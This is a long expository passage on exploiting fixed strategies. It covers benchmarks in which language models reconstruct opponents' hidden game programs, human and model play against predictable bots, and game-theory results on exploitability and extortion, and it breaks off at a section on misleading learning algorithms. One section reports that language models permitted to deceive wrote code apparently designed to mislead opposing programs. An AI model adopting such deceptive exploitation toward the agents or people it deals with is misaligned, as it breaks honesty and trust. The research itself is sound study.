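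Moore is credited with introducing combination-lock machines into this field. Consider a lock that takes six digits, opens if they are all correct, and otherwise resets without any other sign. It needs only 12 states to track how many digits it has received, whether they have all been correct, and whether it is open. But there are a million possible codes, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Finding the code by trial can therefore take a million attempts, while someone who can read it in the lock's program needs only one. Adding a seventh digit adds two states but multiplies the number of codes by ten.

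An observer who predicts that the lock will stay shut can be right 999,999 times running and still have no idea how to open it. The same thing happens to a much better method of prediction, which Blum and Dutz use against their predictable opponents:

1. List every program the opponent might be running.
2. Predict whatever most of them would do next.
3. After each round, cross out every program that would have done something else.

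Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so with a million candidates the method makes fewer than 20 mistakes. It needs no access to the opponent's source code, only a list that includes the right program. Against the lock, it predicts "shut" until the correct code comes up and makes at most one mistake, but it may still take a million attempts for that code to come up.

A strategy can also contain a lock, as Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) show for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*. In each round of this game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper's fixed strategy has two halves, and the first is a cycle of moves that steadily rewards a partner who makes the matching moves. After one wrong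 move, the strategy switches to the second half and keeps defecting until the partner has played one particular string of moves, chosen at random beforehand. If each half has 20 states, a newcomer who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the cycle without a mistake, and only one of about a million strings ends the punishment.

Mor and colleagues also show that such a strategy becomes learnable if the newcomer can assume that the other player uses the simplest machine that would enforce the same terms. The punishment then requires the same move over and over, so there is no random string to guess, and the number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of states instead of exponentially. This assumption is knowledge about how the opponent was built, which the newcomer could not have gained from any amount of watching.

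Reading a program does not always reveal the secrets it protects. Well-made password systems store only a scrambled form of each password, which is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A thief who reads the whole program knows exactly how it checks a password but still has to guess what the password is.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). From the physical stance, the observer uses the object's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes the object will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts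 what such an agent would do.

All three stances apply to the rock-paper-scissors program. An engineer could in principle predict its next move by following the currents in the computer's circuits, but the game would end long before the calculation did. From the design stance, Tom needs only the four rules and the current count. In the tenth round, after nine straight losses, the program shifts to the next move in its order, just as it did after each earlier loss. An observer taking the intentional stance might wrongly predict that the program will try something new because it wants to win. The observer might also guess that a player who keeps losing will eventually walk out, but couldn't get the number ten from that.

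An exploiter takes a modified form of the design stance towards a rule-based system. Dennett's observer assumes that a clock will do what its maker intended, but an exploiter has to distinguish the maker's intention from the actual rules, because it exploits the difference between them. Barbados, for example, had to notice that the extra-time rule depended only on the score.

Dennett thought the practical way to predict a strong chess program's move was to take the intentional stance and look for the best move. But chess programs save time by dropping unpromising lines from their search, and Nashed and Zilberstein mention that an opponent who knows how a program does this could set a trap in a line it is unlikely to examine. Someone relying on the intentional stance would not foresee that the trap could work, since a fully rational player would see it. More generally, the stance works to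 the extent that the system behaves sensibly, and an exploiter looks for cases where it doesn't. In a related observation about Timber Hill, Judge Tønder said that a human would have noticed the losses and stopped.

Predicting the people around a rule-based system, unlike predicting its rules, calls for the intentional stance. Grenada's players worked out what Barbados was doing and attacked both nets, and a human operator blocked one of JPMorgan's payments. An exploiter therefore often needs both stances, one for the rules and one for the people who can change or override them.

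### Three routes to an exploit

Animals exploit fixed responses too, and most of them have nothing like a process model. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly. A female on the ground flashes back after a delay typical of her species, and the male flies towards her flash. In 1965 the entomologist James Lloyd described how females of another genus, *Photuris*, mimic the *Photinus* female's answering flash and eat the male when he arrives. A flash at the right moment triggers the male's approach, but that response evolved for cases where the flash comes from a willing mate.

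Natural selection can produce this timing without any firefly understanding it. Females whose flashes happened to come at roughly the right moment caught more males and left more offspring, which inherited the timing. By this account, the female is an exploiter only in a loose sense, since she need not be doing it deliberately. The process takes many generations, and it works only if the prey's response stays much the same throughout and even a rough imitation brings some benefit.

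An animal can find an exploit by trial and error within its own lifetime. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own web. In 1993 Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox reported that *Portia* plucks the silk in different patterns until the resident spider responds in a useful way, such as by coming closer. It then repeats that pattern, and starts varying again if the pattern stops working. For some common prey it begins with a signal that seems to be inborn, so inborn behaviour can be combined with trial and error. *Portia* can deal with a species its ancestors never met, as long as the prey visibly responds to a partial success and a failed attempt isn't fatal.

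The third route is to derive the exploit from a model of the process, as Tom did. He counted to nine on paper, worked out how a loss would affect the count, and had the whole plan before his first round.

Given thousands of fresh games, selection or trial and error could also gradually arrive at the trick of losing every tenth round, because players who blundered now and then would last longer than players who never did. Only derivation, Tom's method, can reliably produce an exploit on the first attempt, against a response that nobody has ever triggered. This matters most when there is no second attempt, as for Barbados, or when near misses don't help, as with the lock. Selection and trial and error both need partial successes to build on, and getting five of the six digits right does not open the lock even partway.

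A process model also makes it easy to adapt when the rules change. If the program's author lowers the limit from ten losses to seven, Tom changes one number, whereas a player who learned the schedule by trial and error has to lose more games before adapting. Tom can also check all 31 states to prove that no plan wins more than nine rounds for each one lost without driving the program away, which a thousand failed attempts to do better would only suggest.

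A plan derived from a model of the system inherits every error in that model. JPMorgan had studied the Midwestern market's software closely, but its alternating bids there still lost money. Exploiters who can choose tend to combine the methods, deriving a plan from what they know of the rules and testing it on a small scale before relying on it.

### When does a pattern learner have a process model?

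The contrast between Ruth and Tom depends partly on Ruth having settled for a crude pattern. Suppose she had instead studied thousands of the program's games, including many that ended in a walkout, and had learned to predict its behaviour after any mixture of wins, losses and ties. To do that, she would have to distinguish all 31 of its states in some form, because any two lead to different behaviour after some sequence of moves. She would in effect be running a copy of the program. It seems arbitrary to deny that this is a process model just because she built it from observations.

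This objection is right about the end result. Blum and Dutz's method starts with only a list of candidates and a record of play, and crossing out candidates can leave the program itself. Larsen and Veiby got their model from watching prices. How well a model handles unseen cases is a better sign that it is a process model than where it came from, and by that test there are many degrees between Ruth's circle and Tom's four rules.

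But a more powerful learner can't make up for missing evidence. Even a clever analyst can learn almost nothing about a lock's code from a record of failed attempts. If no game in Ruth's records had reached ten losses, she would have had no grounds for choosing a limit of ten over eleven, or over no limit, while Tom could read the number. Moore's result also means that she could not confirm from outside that her learning was complete. She can't use further correct predictions to tell which of the remaining candidates is true until she meets a case on which they disagree.

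## How much does understanding an opponent's program help in practice?

Tom earned 70 points more by knowing the four rules than Ruth did by guessing at a pattern, but that game was designed to make the knowledge valuable. Real programs are often much longer, an observer may recover only part of one, and a player who knows nothing about the program can still improve with practice. Several experiments have measured how well language models and people work out an opponent's program, and some also measured whether doing so helped them win.

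### Reconstructing 75 hidden programs

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani and colleagues started with nearly 15,000 programs that language models had written for CodeClash, a series of programming tournaments. They kept 40 distinct, working programs for each of five games: BattleSnake, where a program steers a snake around a board; RoboCode, where it drives a tank; Halite and RobotRumble, where it commands many pieces at once; and poker. They used the 15 strongest programs in each game as targets, 75 in all, ranging from 29 to 443 lines of code.

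Twelve language models then tried to write a program that behaved like each target, without seeing the target's code. A model had five rounds, each of which went like this:

1. The model receives records of the target playing 20 opponents, with a list of the moments at which its own current program would have acted differently.
2. It may write up to five opponents of its own as probes and watch the target play them.
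3. It revises its program, using at most 30 commands in the round.

The model cannot directly put the target into a chosen situation. To learn what a snake does when trapped in a corner, the model has to write an opponent that traps the snake there.

Rahmani and colleagues score a copy by its action distance from the target. At each moment of a game, they compare the target's action with the one the copy would have chosen in the same situation, and assign a number from 0 (the same action) to 1 (completely different). In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. Poker needs finer grades, because raising by 90 chips when the target raises by 100 is a much smaller error than folding. For a player with 1,000 chips, that raise is at a distance of about 0.015, betting nothing is at 0.67, and folding is at 1. The score for a game is the average over its T moments:

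D = (1/T) × Σ d(copy's action, target's action).

In each game, every model starts with the same simple program. The share of the initial distance that a model closes is 1 − D_min/D₀, where D₀ is the starter program's distance and D_min is the model's lowest average distance in any round. For example, a model that starts at 0.50 and gets down to 0.14 has closed 72% of the distance.

The twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance. Near-perfect copies were rare, and no model closed 99% of the distance on more than seven of the 75 targets. GPT-5.5 reached 83% in a separate test with more reasoning effort and OpenAI's own coding tool. Strong targets were about as easy to reconstruct as weaker ones. When one model repeated the whole task five times, its scores in Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble varied about as much from run to run as from target to target,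 so small differences between models in those games mean little.

The models clearly learned something in most games. Rahmani and colleagues compared four of them with a method that, without any learning, drew five other tournament programs at random and kept the one closest to the target. This method's average distance from the target was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5. In RoboCode, however, the borrowed programs averaged 0.10, which beat three of the four models. Programs written for the same tournament can be so similar that knowing how they are usually built helps more than a lot of observation.

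A copy can score high and still lack the part an exploiter needs. The comparison covers only situations the target reaches in ordinary games and counts each one equally. If a rule changes the target's action once in 1,000 moves, a copy without that rule loses at most 0.001 from its score. Leaving out the rule that made Ruth's opponent walk out would hardly lower the score, although that rule determined how much she could win. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare situations, or ones an adversary brings about, may matter far more than their share of the average.

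### Why probing added so little

Probing helped in 16 of the 20 model-game pairings, but it improved action distance by a mean of only 0.013, compared with typical distances of around 0.2. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, 0.052 on average. GPT-5 gained 0.013, and the two weaker models in the comparison gained almost nothing. Probing sometimes made results worse. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini ended at a distance of 0.32 with probes and 0.21 without.

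One reason is that a probe has to be a working program with a purpose. GPT-5 wrote a careful snake that avoided walls, so games would last longer and put the target in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote an opponent that stood still.

Another likely reason is that the models already had plenty of play to observe. Ruth had seen only a few rounds, so she could learn a lot from a single deliberate loss. A model in *RevengeBench* saw 20 different opponents each round, and its probes could add only five more. Probing should help more when ordinary play never reaches the revealing situation, but that benefit would barely change a score averaged over ordinary play.

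### Inferring scripts from 20 moves

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, compared program reconstruction with two older ways of predicting behaviour. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. Inverse planning assumes that the agent has a goal and works out which goal would make its actions sensible, much as an observer does when taking Dennett's intentional stance. Their own method, ROTE, is closer to the design stance:

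1. A language model reads a short record of an agent's moves and writes about 30 Python programs that might have produced them.
2. Each program gets a starting weight according to how likely the language model was to write it. ROTE then multiplies the weight by 1 − ε for every move the program predicts correctly, and by ε/(n − 1) for every move it gets wrong, where n is the number of possible actions and ε is a small allowance for error.
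3. ROTE discards programs that fit very badly and asks for replacements.
4. The remaining programs vote on the agent's next move, in proportion to their weights.

With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, one that predicts 18 of 20 moves correctly ends up with 2,025 times the weight of one that predicts 16. Blum and Dutz's method crosses out a program after one mistake, whereas ROTE only reduces its weight. This difference matters when the agent is a person, who may follow a routine imperfectly.

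Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid world containing walls and coloured blocks. Ten scripted agents followed routines such as patrolling the walls or collecting blue blocks, and ten people acted out the same routines. A second test used a household simulator in which a language model controlled a robot. The table shows the share of actions that the best version of each method predicted correctly.

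| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten moves | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People acting out the scripts, next ten moves | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings. The grid world result is impressive because the behaviour cloning network had trained on many recordings of the same ten scripted agents, while ROTE was given only 20 moves.

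The win over inverse planning is less convincing because inverse planning mostly did no better than chance. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time with the grid world's six actions and 5% with the robot's 19. Inverse planning scored zero with two of the three language models Jha and colleagues tried, which suggests that it was not working properly with such small models.

The programs also passed a test of whether they captured the process behind the behaviour. After watching an agent in one grid, ROTE predicted its moves in a differently arranged grid without observing it there. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat every alternative. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 25 people who made the same kind of prediction. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, and people did better on tasks with a goal, such as moving all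 the pink blocks into a corner.

Tournament programs seem to need more correction than patrol routines. Rahmani and colleagues tried a reduced version of this approach, in which a model wrote five candidate programs after one round of observation and kept the best. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method, compared with 0.15 when it revised one program over five rounds.

### Does the recovered code win games?

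Predicting an opponent helps an exploiter only if it leads to a better reply. Rahmani and colleagues tested this in four of their games, leaving out poker. Five language models acted as challengers, each writing a program to beat a fixed target. Some challengers knew only the rules, some also had code that a model had reconstructed by observing the target, and some had the target's true code. In each of five rounds, a challenger could revise its program after seeing the results of 30 simulated games.

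For all five challengers, the average win rate was lowest without any code, higher with the imperfect recovered code, and highest with the true code.

Challengers that did badly without the opponent's code gained the most from seeing it, and this relationship was statistically significant for four of the five. Part of the relationship comes from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it, so an unlucky result without code makes the gain look bigger. A challenger that already wins 90% of its games without code can also gain at most 10 percentage points.

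Two design choices probably pushed the results in opposite directions. Rahmani and colleagues used the five targets in each game that models had reconstructed most faithfully, so recovered code for a typical target would presumably help less. But they also told challengers that a well-designed program would "outperform a fragile exploit", and to treat the opponent's code as a source of refinements. Tom's plan of losing every tenth round was the best available, even though it was a fragile exploit that would fail if the limit changed by one. The experiment may therefore understate what an exploiter can gain from the exact code of an opponent that never changes.

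The targets were also easy subjects because they did not hide their strategies, react to being probed or adapt between games. Rahmani and colleagues report 540 tournament runs in the main text and 720 in the appendix, while the design they describe would need 900. The total of about 81,000 simulated games is consistent with 540 runs. It is therefore unclear how much data each average is based on, although the consistent order of the three conditions is some reassurance.

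### People against predictable machines

In an experiment Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul published in 2024, 218 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven bots. Each bot followed a simple rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win roughly nine rounds in ten. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025).

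| What the bot's next move depended on | Number of bots | People's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's | 4 | 58–67% |
| Its own last move and the last result | 2 | 40–41% |
| The last result and how it had last changed its move | 1 | 34% |

Random play wins a third of the time, so people learned nothing measurable about the last bot in 300 rounds. The middle row is more surprising, because one of those bots followed the same win-stay, lose-shift rule as Ruth's opponent, except after a tie. Ruth's opponent seemed to follow a simple cycle because it kept losing. The bots broke their rules in one round out of ten, and a single unexpected tie or win for the bot would have broken the cycle, which may partly explain why people did so badly.

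Some players did well without knowing exactly which program they faced. One reported that playing rock, paper and scissors in order always won or tied. That sequence beats a bot that copies the player's last move and, if the player starts at the right point, a bot that cycles through the moves on its own. Another player guessed that the bot was copying and noticed that it occasionally did something else, but said they didn't care enough to find out when.

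Cross and colleagues built a computer model of a player around the language model GPT-4o to investigate why people struggled with the harder bots. After each round, it generates a possible rule in ordinary English, such as "the opponent beats my last move", and tests its best candidates on the bot's next move. Each candidate has a value V, which is updated by the formula V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once V passes 0.7, which takes about 85% correct predictions, the model uses that rule until V falls back below 0.7.

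This model succeeded and failed against mostly the same bots as people did. Cross and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- When they gave the model the bot's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots.
- When they gave it a list of all seven rules, it did nearly as well, because it soon recognised the right one.
- Letting it keep more proposals at once barely helped beyond the first, and making its proposals more random made it worse.
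- A hint to look at what the bot did after a win, a loss and a tie raised its win rate against the two middle bots to 67% and 72%.

The model could recognise the right rule and use it but seldom thought of it on its own. The exception was the seventh bot, whose rule had nine separate cases and took 352 words to describe. The model struggled to apply that rule even with the description.

People may have the same difficulty thinking of the right rule, but these experiments do not show this, because no human players received the hints. The model's performance also only loosely resembled that of people. It often failed against the bot that copied the player's last move, which people beat easily. Its learning curves correlated with theirs at only 0.38, compared with 0.81 between two halves of the human group.

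### Teaching a program that learns

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2010), Peter Duersch, Albert Kolb, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper studied people who played over the internet against programs that followed standard learning algorithms, whose rules never changed. The players did not know which algorithm they faced. The game was a market in which two firms each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose.

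An example with invented numbers shows how a player can exploit one such algorithm. Production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total output, but never below zero. If the player produced q in the last round, the algorithm produces (120 − q)/2, the output that would have been best against q. If both firms produce 40, each earns 1,600 a round, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. But if the player produces 60 every round, the algorithm settles at 30, and the player earns 1,800 a round while the algorithm earns 900.

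The player can do even better by giving up one round in three:

| Player's output | Program's output | Price | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 | 0 | 48 | 3,456 |
| 48 | 24 | 48 | 2,304 |

Like Tom's deliberate losses, flooding the market helps only later. It earns nothing in the current round, but it makes the program stay out of the next one. Repeating the cycle earns an average of 1,920 a round.

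Duersch and colleagues found that players often tried to influence the programs in this forward-looking way. Players exploited every algorithm except imitation, which copies whichever firm did better in the last round. According to a later theorem, imitation is very hard to beat in many games. An algorithm can adapt to its opponent by following a fixed procedure, and a player who understands that procedure can control what the algorithm learns.

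### Programs that read each other

If an opponent's code is public, nobody has to infer it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand such code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered 88% correctly when descriptive names and comments were removed from the programs, and 84% when every name was replaced with a meaningless string. The models were therefore mostly following the logic of the code. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because a partner that always cooperates would never trigger many of the programs' retaliation rules.

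In the main experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 played each other in pairs. In each of ten rounds, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played a ten-move game. Before writing, each copy could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

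Models with permission to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. These judgements are approximate because another language model, GPT-4o, made them. But the models allowed to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. Both they and the plain maximisers took moderate advantage of the cooperative models.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of reading an opponent's program depends on the program's strategy. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent's program plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Always cooperating earns 30 points over ten moves. A player who has read the code can earn at most 32, by cooperating nine times and defecting on the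 last move. Against a program that always cooperates, the same knowledge would raise the score from 30 to 50, by always defecting. Models in the prisoner's dilemma tended to settle on simple variants of tit-for-tat, so reading their code revealed little to exploit.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a second game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player earns a point for taking any coin, and the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour. The programs for this game became more complex over the rounds, while those for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler.

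In both games, the programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less after that. The models had shifted to analyzing the opponent's code while writing their programs, rather than having the programs do it while running. About 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. Since every model could see its opponent's code, it is impossible to tell from the payoffs how much that access helped.

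### When practice catches up

The round-by-round results in *RevengeBench* are the clearest evidence on whether practice can replace knowledge of an opponent's program. In the first round, seeing the target's true code gave GPT-5 and its smaller relative a large advantage over the same models without it. That advantage shrank towards zero as the uninformed versions saw the results of their games and improved, so the code mainly saved these stronger models time. The advantage lasted for the weaker models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, because they hardly improved without the code, which supplied something they did not find by themselves in five rounds.

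Practice could work there because results accumulated quickly and small improvements were visible. A snake that survives slightly longer wins slightly more of its 30 games, so its author can keep whatever helped. Larsen and Veiby could similarly try a small trade, watch the price and try again. Saving time matters much less to somebody who can play thousands of quick games than it did to Barbados, which had three minutes left.

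More rounds do not help a player who never considers the right kind of rule. People played 300 rounds against the hardest rock-paper-scissors bot and were still at chance by the end, while a hint about where to look greatly improved the computer model's play against the two middle bots. Practice is also a poor way to learn plans that start with a loss, such as flooding a market or deliberately losing every tenth round, because a player who drops whatever fails at first will drop them too. In such cases, even a rough description of the program can be more useful than a long record of games against it, as long as the program's owner has not changed it since.

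## Which fixed strategies can a reasoning opponent exploit, and which can it not?

A player who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors can tell opponents so, and none will win more than a third of the rounds in the long run. The strategy is fixed and fully known, but opponents cannot exploit it. Game theory has a way to measure how much an opponent can gain by exploiting other strategies.

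### Best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be the average points per round that a player earns with strategy x against an opponent using strategy y. An opponent who knows x chooses a best response, the y that makes u(x, y) as small as possible. The value of the game, v, is the most that the player can guarantee against such an opponent:

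v = max_x min_y u(x, y).

The exploitability of x is how far the player falls below that:

e(x) = v − min_y u(x, y).

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the first player alternates between heads and tails, an opponent who knows this can show the opposite side and win every round. The value of the game is 0, so the strategy's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A more complicated rule, such as following the digits of pi, is just as bad once the opponent works it out. If the first player flips a fair coin instead, the opponent wins half the rounds on average whatever they show, so the exploitability is 0.

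A deterministic program can't escape exploitation by learning. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof. An adversary calculates the program's next action and sets the payoffs so that this action earns 0 and every other action earns 1. The program earns nothing, but it must have chosen some action in no more than half the rounds, and playing that action throughout would have earned an average of at least half a point per round. Randomising avoids this only if the adversary cannot predict the outcome. Most software generates "random" numbers by applying a deterministic procedure to a starting number, so an opponent who has both can treat the program as deterministic.

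Exploitability can also lie between these extremes. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. On average, the opponent gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round by playing paper, breaks even with rock and loses 0.1 with scissors. Paper is the best response, so the exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who knows the percentages can play paper from the start. One who has to infer them needs many rounds, because even playing paper every time gives an expected lead of only 10 points after 100 rounds, and luck typically shifts the total by about 8 either way.

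The opponent needs to know the payoffs as well as the strategy to find a best response, because even a player who predicts every move can lose in the games that Blum and Dutz describe.

### What a safe strategy gives up

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. In any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, if the players may randomise, then

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y).

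In matching pennies without randomisation, a player who reveals a strategy before the opponent responds gets −1, while a player who responds to the opponent's strategy gets +1. If the players can flip coins, the payoff is 0 in either order, so a player who randomises in the right proportions loses nothing by publishing them.

A safe strategy might not profit from an opponent's mistakes. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability earns nothing on average, even against somebody who always plays rock.

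To profit from a mistake in rock-paper-scissors, a player has to take a risk. Always playing paper earns 0.1 points a round against the 40/30/30 player, but loses a full point a round if that player notices and switches to scissors. Playing paper half the time and mixing all three moves equally the rest of the time halves both the gain and the possible loss, so the possible loss is still ten times the gain.

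In some other games, a player using the safe strategy gains whenever the opponent chooses badly. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an example in which the safe strategy mixes three actions equally and the opponent has four. Two of the opponent's actions break even against this mix, and the other two lose two-thirds of a point a round. In rock-paper-scissors, every action does equally well against the safe mix, so the opponent can't choose badly.

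The people who live under the rules also have to accept randomising. A football tournament could have drawn lots after 90 minutes to decide whether a level match went to extra time. This would have made it harder for Barbados to plan, but few teams would have thought it fair.

### Copying whoever did better

In some games a deterministic rule can be nearly safe. In the market experiment where people played against learning programs, they exploited every program except the one that copied the more successful firm. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) explains why.

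The imitator repeats its last action unless the opponent earned more in the last round, in which case it copies the opponent's action. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first action, never makes a mistake, looks infinitely far ahead and cares only about building up a lead. The game must be symmetric, meaning both players have the same actions and payoffs. This excludes matching pennies, where only one player wants the coins to match.

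In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table lists the opponent's points first.

| | Imitator swerves | Imitator drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Opponent drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can drive straight and take a lead of 3. The imitator then copies this and drives straight from then on. The opponent cannot increase the lead, since driving straight now earns both players nothing and swerving gives the imitator 3 points more than the opponent. An opponent who wanted a high score rather than a lead would do best to swerve every time, and both players would earn 3 a round.

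Duersch and colleagues call imitation essentially unbeatable in a game if the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in one round. They prove that this is true of every symmetric game with two actions. When the players choose different actions, only one of the two actions can ever earn more, so the opponent can get ahead only once.

The result also covers many games with more actions, including public goods games, arms races and the kind of market used in the experiment. In the earlier example of that market, production was free and the price was 120 minus total output. Suppose the imitator starts by producing 40. The opponent gets the largest lead by producing 60, which earns 1,200 to the imitator's 800. The imitator then produces 60 too, the price falls to zero, and the lead stays at 400. An opponent who wants profit does better to produce 40 every round, so that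 both earn 1,600 each time. This is less than the opponent could average against the best-reply program in that example.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception, because the opponent can beat the imitator every round by rotating through the three moves, as Ruth did for ten rounds. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can build an unlimited lead if and only if the game contains a set of actions in which each action earns less than some other action in the set when played against it. To keep increasing the lead, the opponent has to keep finding an action that beats the one the imitator just copied, and with a finite number of actions, that sequence must eventually loop.

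"Unbeatable" refers only to the difference between the two scores. In the market example, an opponent who cared more about staying ahead than about profit would leave the imitator earning nothing for the rest of the game.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A fixed rule can also exploit an opponent who adapts. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found such rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper uses the usual payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0.

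The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. She chooses the probabilities so that, in the long run, her gain above 1 point a round is a fixed multiple of her opponent's gain above 1 point. For a multiple of 3, one possible set is 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The table shows why the strategy works.

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance she cooperates next | Change from what she just did | Her points above 1, minus three times his |
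|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Her probability of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long match these changes average out to zero. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it averages zero as well. If s_X is her average score and s_Y is his, then

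s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1).

The opponent cannot break this relation. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more of the game or changing strategy quickly doesn't help him.

If he always cooperates, she cooperates in seven rounds out of 11 and defects in the other four. He averages 21/11, about 1.91 points a round, and she averages 41/11, about 3.73. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating and both get 1 point a round. Full cooperation is therefore his best response, although she gains three times as much as he does over what they would get from mutual defection.

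A greedier extortioner can demand a higher multiple, but this gives her opponent less reason to cooperate. With a multiple of 10, full cooperation would earn her about 4.13 and him 1.31. As the multiple grows without limit, his score approaches 1, which he could get by defecting.

Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent who made small changes to his own strategy whenever they raised his score. The extortioner used a multiple of 5. In every simulation, however they weighted the possible changes, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, which earned him 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94, the most she could get from him. They had no general proof that this must happen.

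### Does resistance require a theory of mind?

Press and Dyson claim that only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better, meaning one who recognises that the extortioner has a strategy and might change it in response to what he does. He can then treat her demand as an ultimatum and defect until she offers better terms. With a multiple of 3, he loses 0.91 points a round by refusing to cooperate, but she loses 2.73, so she has a strong reason to give in.

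Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner works only if she is paying attention. If she has set up her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, her opponent gains nothing by refusing. An opponent who understands that she is a fixed program will cooperate, just like one who adapts without understanding. Refusing doesn't require a theory of mind either. A program that always defects refuses automatically, and an extortioner who wants its cooperation would have to change her own strategy. So the result depends at least as much on who can't or won't change strategy as on who understands whom.

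The paper attracted a lot of attention, and Shulman complained of hype and misinterpretation in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). One problem is that beating each opponent doesn't guarantee a high score. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting forever and get 1 point each per round, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze argued in 2013 that extortion is therefore unstable in an evolving population, unless extortioners can recognise one another and behave differently when they meet.

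People also resist extortion. In an experiment published in 2014 by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, extortionate programs outscored their human opponents. But more generous programs earned more overall, because people withheld cooperation from the extortionate ones even when this lowered their own scores.

Later tournaments support the view that no rule is best against everyone. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), a player that inferred other players' preferences, beliefs and strategies from their behaviour did better in evolutionary competition than existing fixed rules, which gives some support to Press and Dyson's emphasis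 on understanding others.

Some fixed rules avoid both extortion and endless defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for deterministic rules that use the last three rounds, cooperate with copies of themselves and never let an opponent finish ahead in the long run. A tiny fraction of the possible rules qualified, including one simple enough to describe in plain language. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can publish one of these rules without letting an opponent outscore it, whereas any deterministic rule in matching pennies loses to an opponent who knows it.

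### How to mislead a learning algorithm

Some learning algorithms guarantee that they will do well whatever the opponent does. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the learner actually earned:

regret per round = (best single action's total − learner's total) / number of rounds.

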